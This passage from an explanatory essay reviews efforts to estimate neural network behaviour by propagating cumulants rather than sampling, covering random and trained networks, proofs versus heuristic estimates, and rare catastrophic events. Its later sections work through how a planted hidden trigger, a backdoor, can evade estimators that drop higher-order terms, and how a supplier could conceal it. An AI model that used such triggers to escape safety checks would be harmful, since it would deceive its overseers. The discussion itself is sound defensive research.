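The main weakness of these methods is that they break down as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center, the research organization that also produced the two papers above, acknowledges this in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* and invites others to improve the methods. In the table, the first three rows come from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues and the last two from the contest. "Better" means a lower squared error for the same amount of computation.

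| Random network | Cumulant methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 256 wide, 2 hidden layers | About 1,000 times better |
| 256 wide, 4 hidden layers | 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 wide, 8 hidden layers | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |
| 1,024 wide, 16 layers | About 200 times better, according to one contestant |
| 256 wide, 32 layers | The best entries mostly used forms of sampling |

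According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organizers chose the 1,024-wide networks partly to help cumulant methods. The figure of 200 comes from *Everything we tried*, a report by the contestant 504aldo, who used a language model to write the code. Tracking third-order cumulants and part of the fourth order reduced 504aldo's squared error to about 1/180 of what covariances alone gave, but took roughly ten times as much computation. These are public leaderboard scores, and the final ranking will use new networks after submissions close on 17 October 2026.

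*A technique census of Phase 1*, another contestant's survey, reports that the gain from a third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. It also notes that neurons near their thresholds tend to switch on together, a familiar cause of error in estimates that treat them separately. Applying the same random network repeatedly causes similar trouble. In *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026), the covariance from a single normal approximation grew without limit. The fix was to follow 100 separate points and redraw them every 10 steps, which reintroduces sampling.

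The results for rare events are more encouraging. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested four-layer networks whose output of interest rarely exceeds a threshold. For events with a probability of roughly two in a million, their estimates had a relative error below 30% and took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation would find such an event only about 1% of the time.

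These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current programs often run more slowly than sampling because the researchers haven't optimized them for the hardware.

### Trained networks

Training can make the terms that an explanation neglects large. The Center says in the same post that particular higher-order cumulants can matter much more after training, so the program would need advice about which ones to track.

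The Alignment Research Center's attempts on trained networks are much smaller. *AlgZoo* describes recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which they read one number at a time.

- The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. The researchers worked out from its weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.
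- For a network with 32 parameters, their estimates were about as efficient as sampling.
- For one with 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%, they have no competitive estimate.

The researchers partly explained the third network. Five of its 16 hidden neurons approximately compute recognizable quantities, such as the largest number so far. But the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers hadn't dealt with the errors in their approximations, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. So they couldn't estimate the effect of what the explanation leaves out, even in a network this small.

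Matching sampling is a demanding standard, and the proofs for the largest-number task don't meet it either. As an estimate of the models' true accuracy, the cubic proof's lower bound is off by more than 4.5 percentage points on average. Running the model on one random list and reporting 100% or 0% would have a smaller typical error (the standard deviation is 2.8 points). Unlike that estimate, the proof's bound can't be higher than the true accuracy.

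### Whether safety needs a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should come with a proof, which others can check, that it meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. A good reason to insist on proof is that exceptions may not arise by chance, since an attacker can search for them and training can select a network that has them. An estimator that is accurate for nearly all random networks may still be wrong about a network chosen because it is unusual.

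For large networks, though, nobody can yet provide what this requires. The general method based on crosscoders gave only a vacuous bound for a four-layer language model. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking each output instead of the network, for instance by proving that a program the AI wrote never accesses certain files. Then it doesn't matter what an explanation of the network leaves out. This works only when someone can state precisely what a safe output is, which is hard for a requirement such as "the model will never lie".

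Defenders of heuristic estimates reply that a proof has to rule out every way errors could align, while an estimate only has to account for the alignments people have found. For the attention matrices that Gross and colleagues studied, treating the leftovers as random did come closer to the true error than any bound that avoided the full calculation. But the estimate was too low, which is more dangerous than too high. Treating errors as random would also have given too low an estimate for the sparse autoencoder errors that Gurnee measured in GPT-2.

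The potential gain for rare events is much larger. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Checking all three conditions on the same three million inputs would probably expose that mistake, but it would probably miss conditions that coincide only once in a billion inputs, which would still make the estimate a billion times too low.

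A hidden trigger could create this kind of dependence. Suppose the 10,000 errors of size 0.01 from the earlier example have independent signs, except on one input in a million, where a trigger makes them all positive and their sum is 100. The trigger raises the correlation between any two errors to only 0.000001, and the variance of the sum from 1 to 1.01. An estimate that used the exact covariances but treated the sum as normally distributed would put the chance of reaching 100 below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, when the true chance is one in a million.

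The trigger does show up in the fourth-order terms. It adds only 10⁻¹⁴ to the average product of any four errors, but there are 10¹⁶ such products, so it raises the average fourth power of the sum from about 3 to 103. A method that drops these terms because each one is tiny will miss the trigger. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that in networks with one hidden layer and arbitrary output weights, the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so the Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there.

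A proof could use the variance alone to bound how often the failure happens. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sum has absolute value 100 or more on at most 1.01/100², or about 0.01%, of inputs. This bound is a hundred times too high, but it holds whatever the trigger does. It requires a proved value for the variance, and it doesn't rule the failure out.

The Center proposes to handle the trigger problem by following training as it happens. A second program would track each update and record the structure that training builds, including any trigger, and the estimator would use that record as advice. The Center expects this to take about as much computation as training itself. The plan assumes that a pattern too unlikely to be chance always has an explanation short enough to write down. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson,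 2025) proposes wide random networks as a test case for a formal version of this assumption, because their outputs are nearly independent when the activation function averages to zero. That independence provides a baseline for detecting real patterns, but it doesn't show that every pattern has a short explanation.

The plan is mostly untested so far. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress but no complete solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The estimator doesn't check the advice it receives. The Center considers this acceptable when the advice comes from a program that observed the training, but someone who downloads a finished model has no record of the training, and a supplier who planted a trigger could leave it out of the advice. The objection about triggers therefore still applies to trained networks.

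Even a correct estimate of one in a million would offer little reassurance if an attacker knew the trigger and could use it every time. The Center therefore proposes searching for the input distribution that makes a catastrophe most likely, while training the model to make it less likely. The estimator would then have to stay accurate on inputs selected because they make failures coincide. The experiments on random networks all used one fixed distribution with independent input coordinates.
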